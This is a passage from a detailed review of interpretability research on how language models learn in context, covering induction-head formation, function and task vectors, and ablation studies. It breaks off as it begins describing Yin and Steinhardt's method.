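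Ablations gave the most direct evidence. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models removed almost all of their in-context learning, but the researchers had no ablations for their full-scale models. They graded their own case accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
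| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence from its architecture experiment alone as weak for large models. The case that induction heads drive in-context learning is strongest for the moment they form, since much could change later in training while the in-context learning score stays constant. The evidence does establish that small models come to rely on a rule that works for any token very early in training, without anyone designing the data to teach it.

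### Why the change is sudden

Training adjusts the weights in small steps, so a sudden new ability needs explaining. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, explained this in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. The model sees N item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and has to give its label. The items and labels are new random vectors every time, so storing them in the weights would be useless. The model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLP layers.

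They proved that if the weights start at zero and the data favour no particular direction, training can move the weights along only 19 directions, however large the model is. They call the position along each direction a pseudo-parameter. Only three of the 19 grew large, and those three make up an induction head:

- α makes each label attend to the item just before it, as a previous-token head does.
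- β makes the repeated item attend to the label that carries information about the same item.
- γ makes the model output the label that this attention retrieves.

When the researchers removed everything except these three, the head formed in much the same way and slightly sooner, so it did not need any other structure to form.

The three appear in the order γ, β, α, the reverse of the order in which the model uses them. At first both heads spread their attention widely, so the second head returns roughly an average of everything in the context. The correct label makes up about 1/N of that average, so learning to output it lowers the loss a little, and γ starts to grow. Attending to the right label becomes useful only after γ has grown. β then grows by using a faint trace of each item that the untrained first head has left on the item's label. This trace is also diluted by about 1/N, so the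 gradient on β is only about 1/N². Once β and γ are in place, a precise previous-token head lowers the loss a lot, and α rises quickly.

Each part is therefore of little use until the others exist, so training shows a long plateau followed by rapid improvement. The total time grows with N², where N is the number of pairs, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it when N is large. The proof assumes that all the vectors are exactly at right angles to each other, that training is continuous, and that the question always concerns the last pair. Simulations matched the predicted timing.

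A general rule can thus develop through small improvements, without the model ever memorising particular pairs. But only the general rule improves performance on this task, so the result doesn't show what training would produce if a narrower solution also worked.

### How much repetition it takes

Ordinary text rewards many things besides copying. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of English web text and recorded when the best prefix-matching score began to rise. They varied the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each training text, and the batch size B, the number of texts the model processes before each update to its weights. Two formulas describe the results:

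updates before induction heads form = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

tokens before induction heads form = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

T is a constant of about 574,000. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a batch size of 16, the formulas predict formation after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Raising the batch size to 512 cuts the updates to about 780 but raises the tokens to about 407 million. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference, which fits the common window that Olsson and colleagues saw in models of different sizes.

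Here, a longer context reduces the number of updates needed to form induction heads, whereas in the analysis by Muşat and colleagues it delays the induction head. In the item-and-label task, a longer context only adds wrong answers to search through, but in ordinary text it also gives the model more tokens to learn from at each update and more repeated word pairs. Aoyama and colleagues explain a similar conflict with another study the same way. When they cut the context to 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed within the billion tokens of training.

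They then separated two kinds of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens at which some earlier token [A], once followed by [B], occurs again. Reliability is how often [B] then follows again. The researchers built artificial texts from the word-pair statistics of real web text, set the two quantities to chosen values and trained 60 models, one for each combination. The models with induction heads and the models without them fell on either side of a boundary, roughly where

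reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The formula puts the boundary at a reliability of about 37% when the frequency is 10%, and about 89% when the frequency is 1%. Because the formula is a smooth fit, it isn't exact near the boundary. At a frequency of 10%, a reliability of 30% was already enough.

Reliability, meaning how often [B] follows [A], mattered more than twice as much as frequency, meaning how often [A] recurs. If [A] recurs at 10% of tokens and [B] follows 90% of the time, 9% of the tokens complete a repeated pair. The share is the same if [A] recurs at 90% of tokens and [B] follows 10% of the time. Induction heads formed in training on the first text but not on the second, where a model that always copied would be wrong nine times out of ten. This is the best direct support for the claim that the data have to reward the mechanism, because induction heads formed or failed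 to form as the reward varied.

Repetition alone was not enough for induction heads to form. In a further experiment with fully synthetic data, the underlying statistics sometimes made each token independent of the one before. In those cases, no induction heads formed by the prefix-matching measure, even with frequency and reliability both at 90%, though other measures showed some partial copying. Two other properties of natural language mattered only near the boundary: a Zipfian distribution, in which a few words are very common and many are rare, and groups of words that behave alike. At a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, induction heads formed only in text that had both of these properties as well as dependence between neighbouring words.

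### Which text does the work

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads back to individual training samples in the Pythia models. They used influence functions, which estimate how an outcome would change if one training sample counted slightly more. The usual outcome is the loss on some test text. Chen and colleagues replaced it with f, a measure of how well the head performs induction, and looked only at the weights of that head:

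influence of sample z = − (gradient of the loss on z) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of f)

Both gradients measure how a quantity changes as the head's weights change, and H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the loss. Roughly, a sample has a high influence if learning from it also makes the head behave more like an induction head.

To check this estimate, the researchers retrained four models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, while either ignoring or repeating the high-influence samples, which made up at most 10% of the data. Ignoring them delayed or suppressed the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to random samples had hardly any effect.

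Many of the most influential training samples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, computer code, database entries, and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". Copying earlier tokens is a reliable way to predict such text, even when the text has little value to a human reader. The heads' copying isn't limited to this kind of text, since their scores are measured on random tokens.

The influential samples were spread evenly over the whole period studied, rather than clustered just before the heads appeared. Influential samples from before or after that period worked as well within it as samples from the period itself. The scores still rose when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples. Chen and colleagues concluded that progress accumulates steadily until the ability appears all at once, as one would expect if each part of the circuit does little before the others exist.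 Models trained with and without the influential samples ended up with similar scores, so those samples changed how fast the heads formed, but ordinary text was enough to form them.

The same interventions changed the in-context learning score, which got worse when the researchers hindered the heads' formation and better when they promoted it. This is stronger evidence of a causal link than the original observation that the two arise together, but repetitive text may also teach other ways of using context, and Chen and colleagues accept that hidden common causes remain possible.

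They also had a language model find patterns in the influential samples and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by about 10–16%. Text based on the smallest model's samples helped the largest model more than text based on its own samples (9.8% against 2.6%). Models of different sizes seem to learn the rule from the same kind of structure, whatever the text is about.

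### The heads change while the function stays

An induction head does not necessarily form in the phase change and then keep doing its job until training ends. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared snapshots of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each have about a billion active parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its seven billion weights for each token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the token that induction would pick was at least 50 times its attention to other positions.

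Such heads appeared after about 6 billion tokens in Pythia and 10 billion in OLMo, and they were already present in OLMoE's first public snapshot, at 20 billion. All three points are within roughly the first 2% of training, but the set of heads had changed by the end. Xu measured the overlap between the first and final circuits as the number of heads in both, divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. For example, two four-head circuits that share two heads have an overlap of 2/6, or 0.33.

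In OLMo, the overlap was low only because new heads joined. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the background attention to 3 and 1 times, while another head rose from 25 to 165 times.

Ablations showed that a head can lose its induction attention pattern and still contribute to induction. In Pythia, removing the heads that later lost the pattern cut accuracy on induction prompts by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but made no real difference at the end of training. By then these heads had become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Removing the corresponding OLMoE heads cut accuracy by 10.3 points early in training and still cut it by 4.0 points at the end. The two strongest of these heads had become duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its own earlier occurrence.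 Xu argues that they had moved to another step of the same circuit, since finding the earlier occurrence is part of induction. Removing one of them still cut accuracy by 3.1 points, although by then its attention pattern no longer looked like induction.

These results come from one training run per model, and only OLMoE had heads that moved to duplicate detection. The accuracy figures also fit poorly with Xu's conclusion that the induction ability is stable while its parts change. At the end of training, the models answered only about 4–5% of the prompts correctly. Earlier in training, removing a group of heads lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points, so accuracy must then have been at least 10%, and the ability seems to have shrunk by half or more on this test. The prompts contain a single repeated pair among about 250 random tokens, and performance on ordinary text may have held up better.

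Turnover among heads suggests that training selects for the function, largely regardless of which heads perform it. This is expected if following the rule improves predictions on the training data. Turnover also means that a circuit map made from an early snapshot will be partly wrong for the finished model.

The amount of turnover depends on how the model is trained. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studies models that start with few layers and add more during training by copying existing ones. Most of the strongest induction heads in the final three-billion-parameter model were copies of early induction heads that had been trained further, and two of the top twelve had started with low scores. FV heads emerged later than induction heads in these models.

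### When copying gives way to memory

A general mechanism can also disappear after it has formed. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on synthetic data where the models could work out the answer either from the context or from associations stored in their weights (in-weights learning). In-context learning emerged first, then gave way to in-weights learning. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer could not have seen from the loss curve that in-context learning was fading. The same thing happened across a range of model sizes and datasets.

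This is the most serious problem for a simple version of the claim about general mechanisms. The general strategy helped predict the training data, and the model learned it. But stored associations also helped, and with enough training they replaced the general strategy.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) presents a small mathematical model in which an in-context strategy and a strategy that relies on the weights both compete with and help each other while they develop. The in-context strategy is faster to learn, but the data can favour the other one in the long run. Using the same exemplar (one particular instance of a class, such as one person's drawing of the letter "k") in the context and in the question removed that advantage and made in-context learning last. An exact match is then enough, whereas with a different drawing the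 model has to recognise that the two are alike and can get this wrong. That may be why relying on the weights had no advantage when the drawings were the same.

The variety of the data also matters. Aoyama and colleagues describe experiments by Chan et al. (2022) on classifying images from a few examples. Models relied more on context and less on their weights when similar items were clustered, when items within a class varied, and when class membership changed between sequences. Giving the labels a Zipfian distribution was the only change that led models to use both context and weights well.

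Natural text contains some facts that are the same in every document, such as the capital of France, and some details that are specific to one document, such as the surname of a character in a new story. A model can store the first kind, but copying the second kind from context stays useful however long training lasts. That would explain why induction heads are still present in fully trained language models, while in-context learning faded in synthetic tasks with a fixed set of associations to learn. This is an inference, because the experiments on transience used synthetic data.

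Longer training doesn't always favour memory. Some of Li and Webb's models switched to the general rule late in training. Singh and colleagues' synthetic models could answer every question from their weights, so losing the general strategy didn't hurt their performance. A model that regularly encounters new names would do worse without it.

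## What is a function vector, and how is it extracted?

An induction head copies something already in the prompt, but the answer to a few-shot prompt often isn't there. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", the model has to get "slow" from what it learned in training, and the examples only show which kind of answer is wanted. In 2023, two groups independently isolated this information about the task as a vector and used it to make a model do the task with no examples in the prompt.

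*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds a function vector from the outputs of a few attention heads. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) instead copies the whole residual stream at one position and calls the result a task vector.

### Task vectors

Hendel and colleagues tested the idea that a model handles a few-shot prompt in two stages. Up to some layer L, it compresses the examples S into a vector θ. After that, it applies the rule in θ to the question x:

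θ = A(S)

answer = f(x; θ)

A normal run of the model doesn't keep these stages apart, because the early layers can already attend to the question and the late layers can still attend to the examples. The researchers separated them in two steps:

1. They gave the model the examples followed by a dummy question, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", and recorded the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L. This is θ, and it can't depend on the real question.
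2. They ran the model on the real question alone, "Corn →", and replaced the stream at the arrow after layer L with θ. This prompt contains no examples for the later layers to attend to.

If the model now answers "Yellow", θ contained everything it needed from the examples. Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with the examples in the prompt. The question alone gave only 10–20%. Results varied a lot between tasks, though. In Pythia 2.8B, θ worked as well as the examples for capitalizing a letter, but accuracy on English-to-Spanish translation fell from 76% to 26%.

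In another experiment, the researchers left the examples in the prompt and inserted a θ from a different task. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and θ came from a task of putting them into the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples picked the last item of a list and θ came from a task of picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time. So the model mostly followed θ even when it could have used the examples.

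Hendel and colleagues also converted θ into tokens, using the same step that turns the final residual stream into logits. For French-to-English translation in LLaMA 13B, the top ten tokens included "English", which never appeared in the prompt, and "translate" ranked a little lower. In Pythia 12B the same method gave mostly letters and common words such as "in" and "and", so this evidence is inconsistent. The study covered simple tasks with one-token answers, and it did not establish how θ forms or how the later layers use it.

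### Building a vector from attention heads

Todd and colleagues began with a similar experiment on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They averaged the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added the average at layer 12 while the model processed a single word with no examples. GPT-J then gave the antonym 24.3% of the time. But the residual stream at that position also holds much that is unrelated to the task, so they looked for the components that add the task information. They searched only attention heads, since these move information from the examples to the last position.

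The extraction has five steps:

1. Collect prompts for a task t, each with ten correct examples and then a question, and keep those that the model answers correctly. For each head h, average its output at the last token over 100 such prompts.
2. Make uninformative prompts by shuffling the labels, so that the examples might read "hot: small, big: slow". The words and the layout stay the same, but the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
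3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace the output of one head with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. This gain is the causal indirect effect (CIE).
4. Average the gain over shuffled prompts and over tasks to get the average indirect effect (AIE), and rank the heads by it.
5. Take the highest-ranked heads and add up their averages for task t. The sum is the function vector.

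In symbols, with P̃ for a shuffled prompt, ā(h, t) for the average in step 1, and H for the set of top heads:

CIE(h, P̃) = P(right answer on P̃, with head h's output set to ā(h, t)) − P(right answer on P̃)

AIE(h) = average of CIE(h, P̃) over all tasks and their shuffled prompts

v(t) = sum of ā(h, t) over the heads h in H

The set of heads H is the same for every task, so the antonym vector and the capital-city vector differ only in the heads' average outputs.

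Here is an example with made-up numbers. Suppose a model has four heads and there are two tasks. On the shuffled prompts, the model gives the right antonym a probability of 0.10 and the right capital 0.20.

| Head | Antonym after substitution | Gain | Capital after substitution | Gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
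| C | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If H is limited to two heads, it consists of A and B. Suppose the residual stream has only three dimensions, and that on antonym prompts A's average output is (0.4, −0.1, 0.2) and B's is (0.1, 0.3, 0.0). The antonym vector is their sum, (0.5, 0.2, 0.2).

Head C matters most for antonyms but is not selected because it does nothing for capitals. Ranking heads by their average effect over tasks therefore favours heads that serve many tasks, which could explain part of the vectors' apparent generality. This bias seems small in GPT-J, where Todd and colleagues found that the heads with large effects were fairly consistent across tasks.

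For GPT-J, they measured the effect over 18 tasks with 25 shuffled prompts each and kept 10 of the model's 448 heads, because adding more brought little improvement on most tasks. They kept more heads for larger models, up to 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. Individual heads have modest effects. The best head raised the probability of the right answer by about 0.05 on average in GPT-J and about 0.04 in Llama 2 70B. The selected heads attend mainly to the outputs in the examples ("cold" and "small" in the antonym prompt). In GPT-J, three of them also score fairly high as induction heads.

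The two kinds of vector differ in what they contain and in how the researchers insert them:

| | Task vector | Function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The whole residual stream at the last position, after one layer | The summed average outputs of a few heads |
| Prompts needed to build it | One, with a dummy question | 100 per task, plus shuffled prompts to choose the heads |
| Insertion | Replaces the stream | Added to the stream |

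Replacing the stream wipes out whatever the model had computed at that position, while adding a vector leaves it in place.

### Other ways to choose the heads

Testing heads one at a time in GPT-J takes about 200,000 runs of the model (448 heads × 18 tasks × 25 prompts). Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, chose heads with a single run. They averaged each head's attention from one kind of token to another to predict what the head normally adds to the stream, then ranked heads by how far their actual output departed from this prediction. The departures themselves worked as function vectors, with accuracy after transfer comparable to that of the causal method. This supports the view that the vector holds information from the particular prompt rather than from the head's usual behaviour.

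The selected heads may not all support the answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides task-sensitive heads into "writers", which support the answer, and "cancellers", which suppress it. The ranking by AIE picks heads that help when substituted one at a time, but they may not all help when they act together. According to *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), only a few heads have any measurable causal effect, and most of these are not the heads whose output stays the same when the prompt format changes.

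### How well the vector transfers

Todd and colleagues tested each function vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J). They did this on prompts with shuffled labels and on zero-shot prompts. Their main results cover six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals of countries, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals.

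| Model | Shuffled labels, no vector | Shuffled labels, with vector | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The baseline is much higher with shuffled labels because those prompts still reveal a lot about the task. A list of countries wrongly matched with capitals still shows that the answer should be a capital, and the model can often give the correct one. The zero-shot test is therefore harder, since the vector has to supply all the information about the task.

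These figures cover only questions the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so 57.5% means the vector restored a little over half of what GPT-J could do with examples. The filter makes sense because no vector can make a model name a capital it doesn't know. The result doesn't seem to depend on keeping only easy questions, since accuracy fell only slightly, on a few tasks, when Todd and colleagues repeated the zero-shot test on GPT-J without the filter. When an answer was several tokens long, they checked only its first token, which makes the test somewhat easier.

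On 34 further tasks, function vectors gave GPT-J an average accuracy of 46.1% zero-shot and 80.4% with shuffled labels. Llama 2 70B reached 74.2% and 93.0%. Many of these tasks have their answer in the prompt, such as picking the fruit from a list of animals. In GPT-J, some vectors had little effect on zero-shot prompts, including those for synonyms, the sentiment of a film review, the sport an athlete plays and changing a first letter to lower case.

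Todd and colleagues also added the averaged residual stream, as in their first experiment, and got only 9.5% accuracy on GPT-J's zero-shot prompts. This doesn't show that function vectors work better than task vectors, because Hendel and colleagues replaced the stream instead of adding to it, and chose the best layer for each model.

A vector could still depend on the layout of the prompts it came from. The original prompts marked each input with "Q:" and each output with "A:". The researchers tried GPT-J on 20 other layouts, such as an arrow between input and output, and the same vectors gave 40.0% zero-shot accuracy against a baseline of 6.2%. The spread was wide, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. Then they dropped the question-and-answer layout altogether and put a word into an ordinary sentence for GPT-J to continue:

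| Sentence to continue | Antonym appears, no vector | Antonym appears, with vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| A sentence about looking x up in a dictionary | 2.7% | 46.0% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The low baselines are expected, because nothing in these sentences calls for an antonym. The important result is that a vector extracted from lists of word pairs changed how the model continued ordinary prose. Vectors for the other tasks also worked, though at varying rates. The French vector produced the right translation between 19% and 51% of the time, depending on the sentence. The capital-city vector made GPT-J continue "A couple years ago I visited Mongolia, and I was" with "in Ulaanbaatar".

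This test was more lenient than the zero-shot one because the researchers added the vector again at every new token and counted a success if the antonym appeared anywhere in the first five. The vector's effect is also imprecise. With the antonym vector, GPT-J falsely wrote that "erroneous" can be understood as a synonym for "correct". The English-to-French vector sometimes made the model continue in French after translating the word.

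### Why the vector only triggers the task

The vector for a task is the same for every question, yet adding it leads the model to "Rome" for Italy and "Minsk" for Belarus, so it can't contain the answers. Todd and colleagues therefore describe it as a reference to a function, much like the name a program uses to call a procedure stored elsewhere. They wanted to rule out the alternative that the vector is a simple offset between words. Researchers had long known that in some models the difference between the vectors for "Paris" and "France" is close to the difference between those for "Rome" and "Italy", so adding it to a country's vector gives roughly the vector for its capital.

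The strongest evidence that a function vector is not an offset is that its effect depends on the layer where researchers add it. The effect is largest in the early and middle layers and drops sharply about two-thirds of the way through the model. In Llama 2 70B the drop comes after layer 48 of 80. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector that directly raised the logits of the right words would work just as well near the end as in the middle. The drop means that later layers have to process the vector before it affects the answer.

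Summing the average outputs of heads from many layers and adding the total at one layer is somewhat artificial, so the researchers also tried adding each head's average output at its own layer. Peak accuracy was typically about the same, though it was lower for French and higher for past tenses.

Tasks that run in a circle give a simple mathematical argument. If adding v to a word w gave its antonym w′, adding v to w′ would have to give w back:

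w + v = w′ and w′ + v = w, so 2v = 0

If a fixed offset turned each month's vector into the next, adding it twelve times would lead back to the starting month. The offset would then have to be zero, and the vectors for all the months would be identical. The days of the week lead to the same contradiction after seven steps. Yet a single function vector made GPT-J give "Monday" after "Sunday", "January" after "December" and "a" after "z". The function vector therefore can't be a fixed offset that leads directly to the answer, but this doesn't show how the later layers produce the answer. They could be looking it up in a stored list.

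The researchers' third argument is that the vector does more than make certain words more likely. Converted directly into tokens, the capital-city vector gives Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, as if it simply favoured capitals. But new vectors built to favour the same top 100 words to the same degree usually worked much worse. The imitation antonym vector got 4.8% of zero-shot questions right, against 48.2% for the real one. Matching the whole vocabulary raised this to 39.6%, and for French the imitation got 42.0%, close to the original's 44.7%. This argument is therefore weaker than the other two.

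Looking at which words the vector made more likely is more informative. For South Africa, the vector raised the log-probability of the first token of "Pretoria" by 4.7 and that of "London" by only 1.3. Other South African cities also gained more than London. The model was combining the vector with the question rather than favouring capitals in general.

The transfer results don't show whether the triggered procedure is general. Training data repeatedly pairs countries with their capitals and verbs with their past tenses, so the vector may only select one of many stored lists. That would still be a general mechanism for selecting narrow abilities, but a much more modest one than a general mechanism for working out answers.

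### Adding vectors together

If function vectors refer to procedures, it might be possible to combine them. Todd and colleagues tested this on lists of words such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and giving the capital of the first item, and calculated a vector for a fourth task:

v(capital of last) = v(copy last) + v(capital of first) − v(copy first)

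Subtracting the "copy first" vector from the "capital of first" vector should leave only the change from country to capital. Adding the "copy last" vector should then apply that change to the last item, so the new vector should produce "Paris" for the list above.

The table compares three ways to make the model do the combined task: ten examples in the prompt, a function vector extracted from such examples, and the calculated vector. The researchers counted every question here, including those the model gets wrong with examples in the prompt.

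| Task on the last item | GPT-J: examples | GPT-J: extracted | GPT-J: calculated | Llama 2 70B: examples | Llama 2 70B: extracted | Llama 2 70B: calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the country | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |

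In Llama 2 70B, the calculated vector was at least as good as the extracted one on all eight combined tasks tested. Where it did badly, as on French, the extracted vector did badly too, so addition was not the cause. Results were less consistent in the smaller models. For capitals, GPT-J did much better with the calculated vector than with ten examples, but in Llama 2 13B the extracted vector reached 73% and the calculated one only 37%.

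All eight tasks involve picking an item and then transforming it. Todd and colleagues suggest that adding function vectors works because models use separate mechanisms for the two steps. The experiment shows that function vectors can be combined for this simple kind of task, but it didn't test chains of two transformations, such as finding a country's capital and then translating its name.

### What each example contributes

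An average over 100 prompts can't show how a model builds the vector from the examples in a single prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, using six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models and prompts with three, five or ten examples. They located the FV heads as before but defined a separate vector for each prompt as the sum of those heads' outputs at the prompt's last token.

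They then measured what one example provides on its own. For example i, they blocked attention from the last token to every other example, leaving only example i and the question, and extracted the vector again. Call this v_i. If the examples simply add up, one set of weights should reconstruct the full vector for many different prompts:

v(prompt) ≈ w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + ... + w_n v_n

In Gemma 2 2B, the reconstructed vectors pointed in almost the same direction as the real ones, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Inserting the reconstructions into zero-shot prompts recovered most of the real vectors' effect.

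This result was not guaranteed, even though a head's output is by definition a weighted average, because the attention weights depend on the whole prompt and blocking some examples could have changed all of them. Wang and colleagues also compared their fit with two controls. When they scrambled the directions of the v_i, the similarity fell to nearly zero. When they took the v_i from other prompts for the same task, it was still often 0.80–0.85. So most of each example's contribution is common to the task, and a smaller part is specific to the example.

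The weights depend on how informative the examples are. The researchers showed this by making some examples ambiguous. In a past-tense task, "let: let" fits both "give the past tense" and "repeat the word", while "make: made" fits only the first. They fitted the weights in the normal model and in a version where the examples couldn't attend to one another. In the ambiguous task below, only examples 2 and 4 are unambiguous.

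| Task and model | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Example 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, examples isolated | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Capitals, normal model | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Ambiguous past tense, examples isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguous past tense, normal model | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

When the examples are isolated, the later ones tend to have more weight. In the normal model, examples 2 and 4 dominate the ambiguous task, and the weight of the last example, which was the largest under isolation, drops to about zero. Attention shifts in the same way. In a version with ten examples, three of them unambiguous, those three received 32% of the FV heads' attention to the examples when isolated, barely more than their share of the prompt, and 61% in the normal model.

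Letting the examples attend to one another could improve the vector by changing where the FV heads attend (the QK circuit) or by changing what they read there (the values). Wang and colleagues separated the two by extracting vectors with the queries and keys from one model and the values from the other. Write F(q, v) for the accuracy after inserting the vector, where q is 1 if the queries and keys come from the normal model and 0 if they come from the isolated one, and v does the same for the values. The contribution of the queries and keys is their average gain across both settings of the values:

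contribution of QK = ½ × [F(1, 0) − F(0, 0)] + ½ × [F(1, 1) − F(0, 1)]

Across 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, number of examples and order of examples, changes in the queries and keys added at least five percentage points in 146, and changes in the values did so in 56. On ordinary tasks, neither change added five points in 48 of 90 combinations. Comparing examples therefore helps mainly by making the heads attend to the right ones, and it matters mostly when the prompt is ambiguous.

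The FV heads favoured the examples that best identified the task, whereas in several mathematical models of in-context learning, attention favours the examples that most resemble the question. When the researchers swapped in unrelated examples while computing the final token's query, attention moved away from the informative examples on most ambiguous tasks. Swapping the question mainly reduced the total attention to the examples, except on capitalisation, where the question mattered more.

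The accuracies in this study are best cases because the researchers tried many layers and strengths for each vector and kept the best result. The tasks are short mappings from one word or name to another, so the additive account may not extend to long reasoning.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples and works in a new prompt like a single representative example. The decomposition supports the linear-combination claim for function vectors. If the other claim is also right, a vector can convey no more than one well-chosen example could, and it should fail on tasks that require several different examples to identify.

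## Which of the two mechanisms carries few-shot learning?

A function vector can make a model do a task with no examples in the prompt, but that doesn't show that the model depends on FV heads when it does have examples. Olsson and colleagues had earlier proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. One way to compare the two is to ablate each kind of head and see which ablation stops a model from learning a task from its prompt. Two groups did this and reached opposite conclusions, mostly because they removed different heads and measured in-context learning differently.

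### The case for induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested Llama-3-8B (1,024 attention heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304). They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and ablated the top 1% and the top 3%, replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary English text. As a control, they ablated equal numbers of random heads from the same layers, in case some layers matter more than others.

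Their main tasks used patterns the models were unlikely to have learned in training. In one, the examples labelled a letter sequence "Foo" if it repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it was random. In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" meant a piece of furniture followed by a profession. Without examples, the models did no better than guessing. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples, or twenty for the last task.

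| Task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pair (X H X H) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Repeated last letter (V D D D) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Mirrored letters (X B V B X) | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs, two classes | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
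| Word pairs, four classes | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |

Removing about ten heads lowered the model's accuracy on repeated pairs by 31.6 percentage points, almost six times the drop from removing the same number of random heads. InternLM2-20B was less sensitive. Removing 1% of its heads lowered its accuracy on the same task from 88.1% to 73.4%, and removing 3% made little further difference.

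Crosbie and Shutova also tried standard language tasks, where a model can often answer without examples. Here they measured how much the examples helped:

benefit of examples = accuracy with ten examples − accuracy with none

In Llama-3-8B, ablating the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut the benefit of ten examples over none by 63.8% on judging whether a sentence is subjective, while ablating random heads cut it by 11.8%. On classifying the sentiment of film reviews, ablating the induction heads cut the benefit by 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. On detecting hate speech, the effects of ablating induction heads and random heads did not clearly differ.

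*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) used the same kind of letter patterns in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. It reports that removing one top induction head had little effect, while removing more than three effectively ended the model's ability to detect the patterns from ten examples. It also reports that removing heads easily breaks the model, so general damage may explain some of the loss.

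Crosbie and Shutova concluded that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of few-shot learning. They did not claim that induction heads are the only mechanism, and they pointed out that disabling one mechanism can't show whether others contribute too.

### The case for FV heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head directly in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. Their method had three steps:

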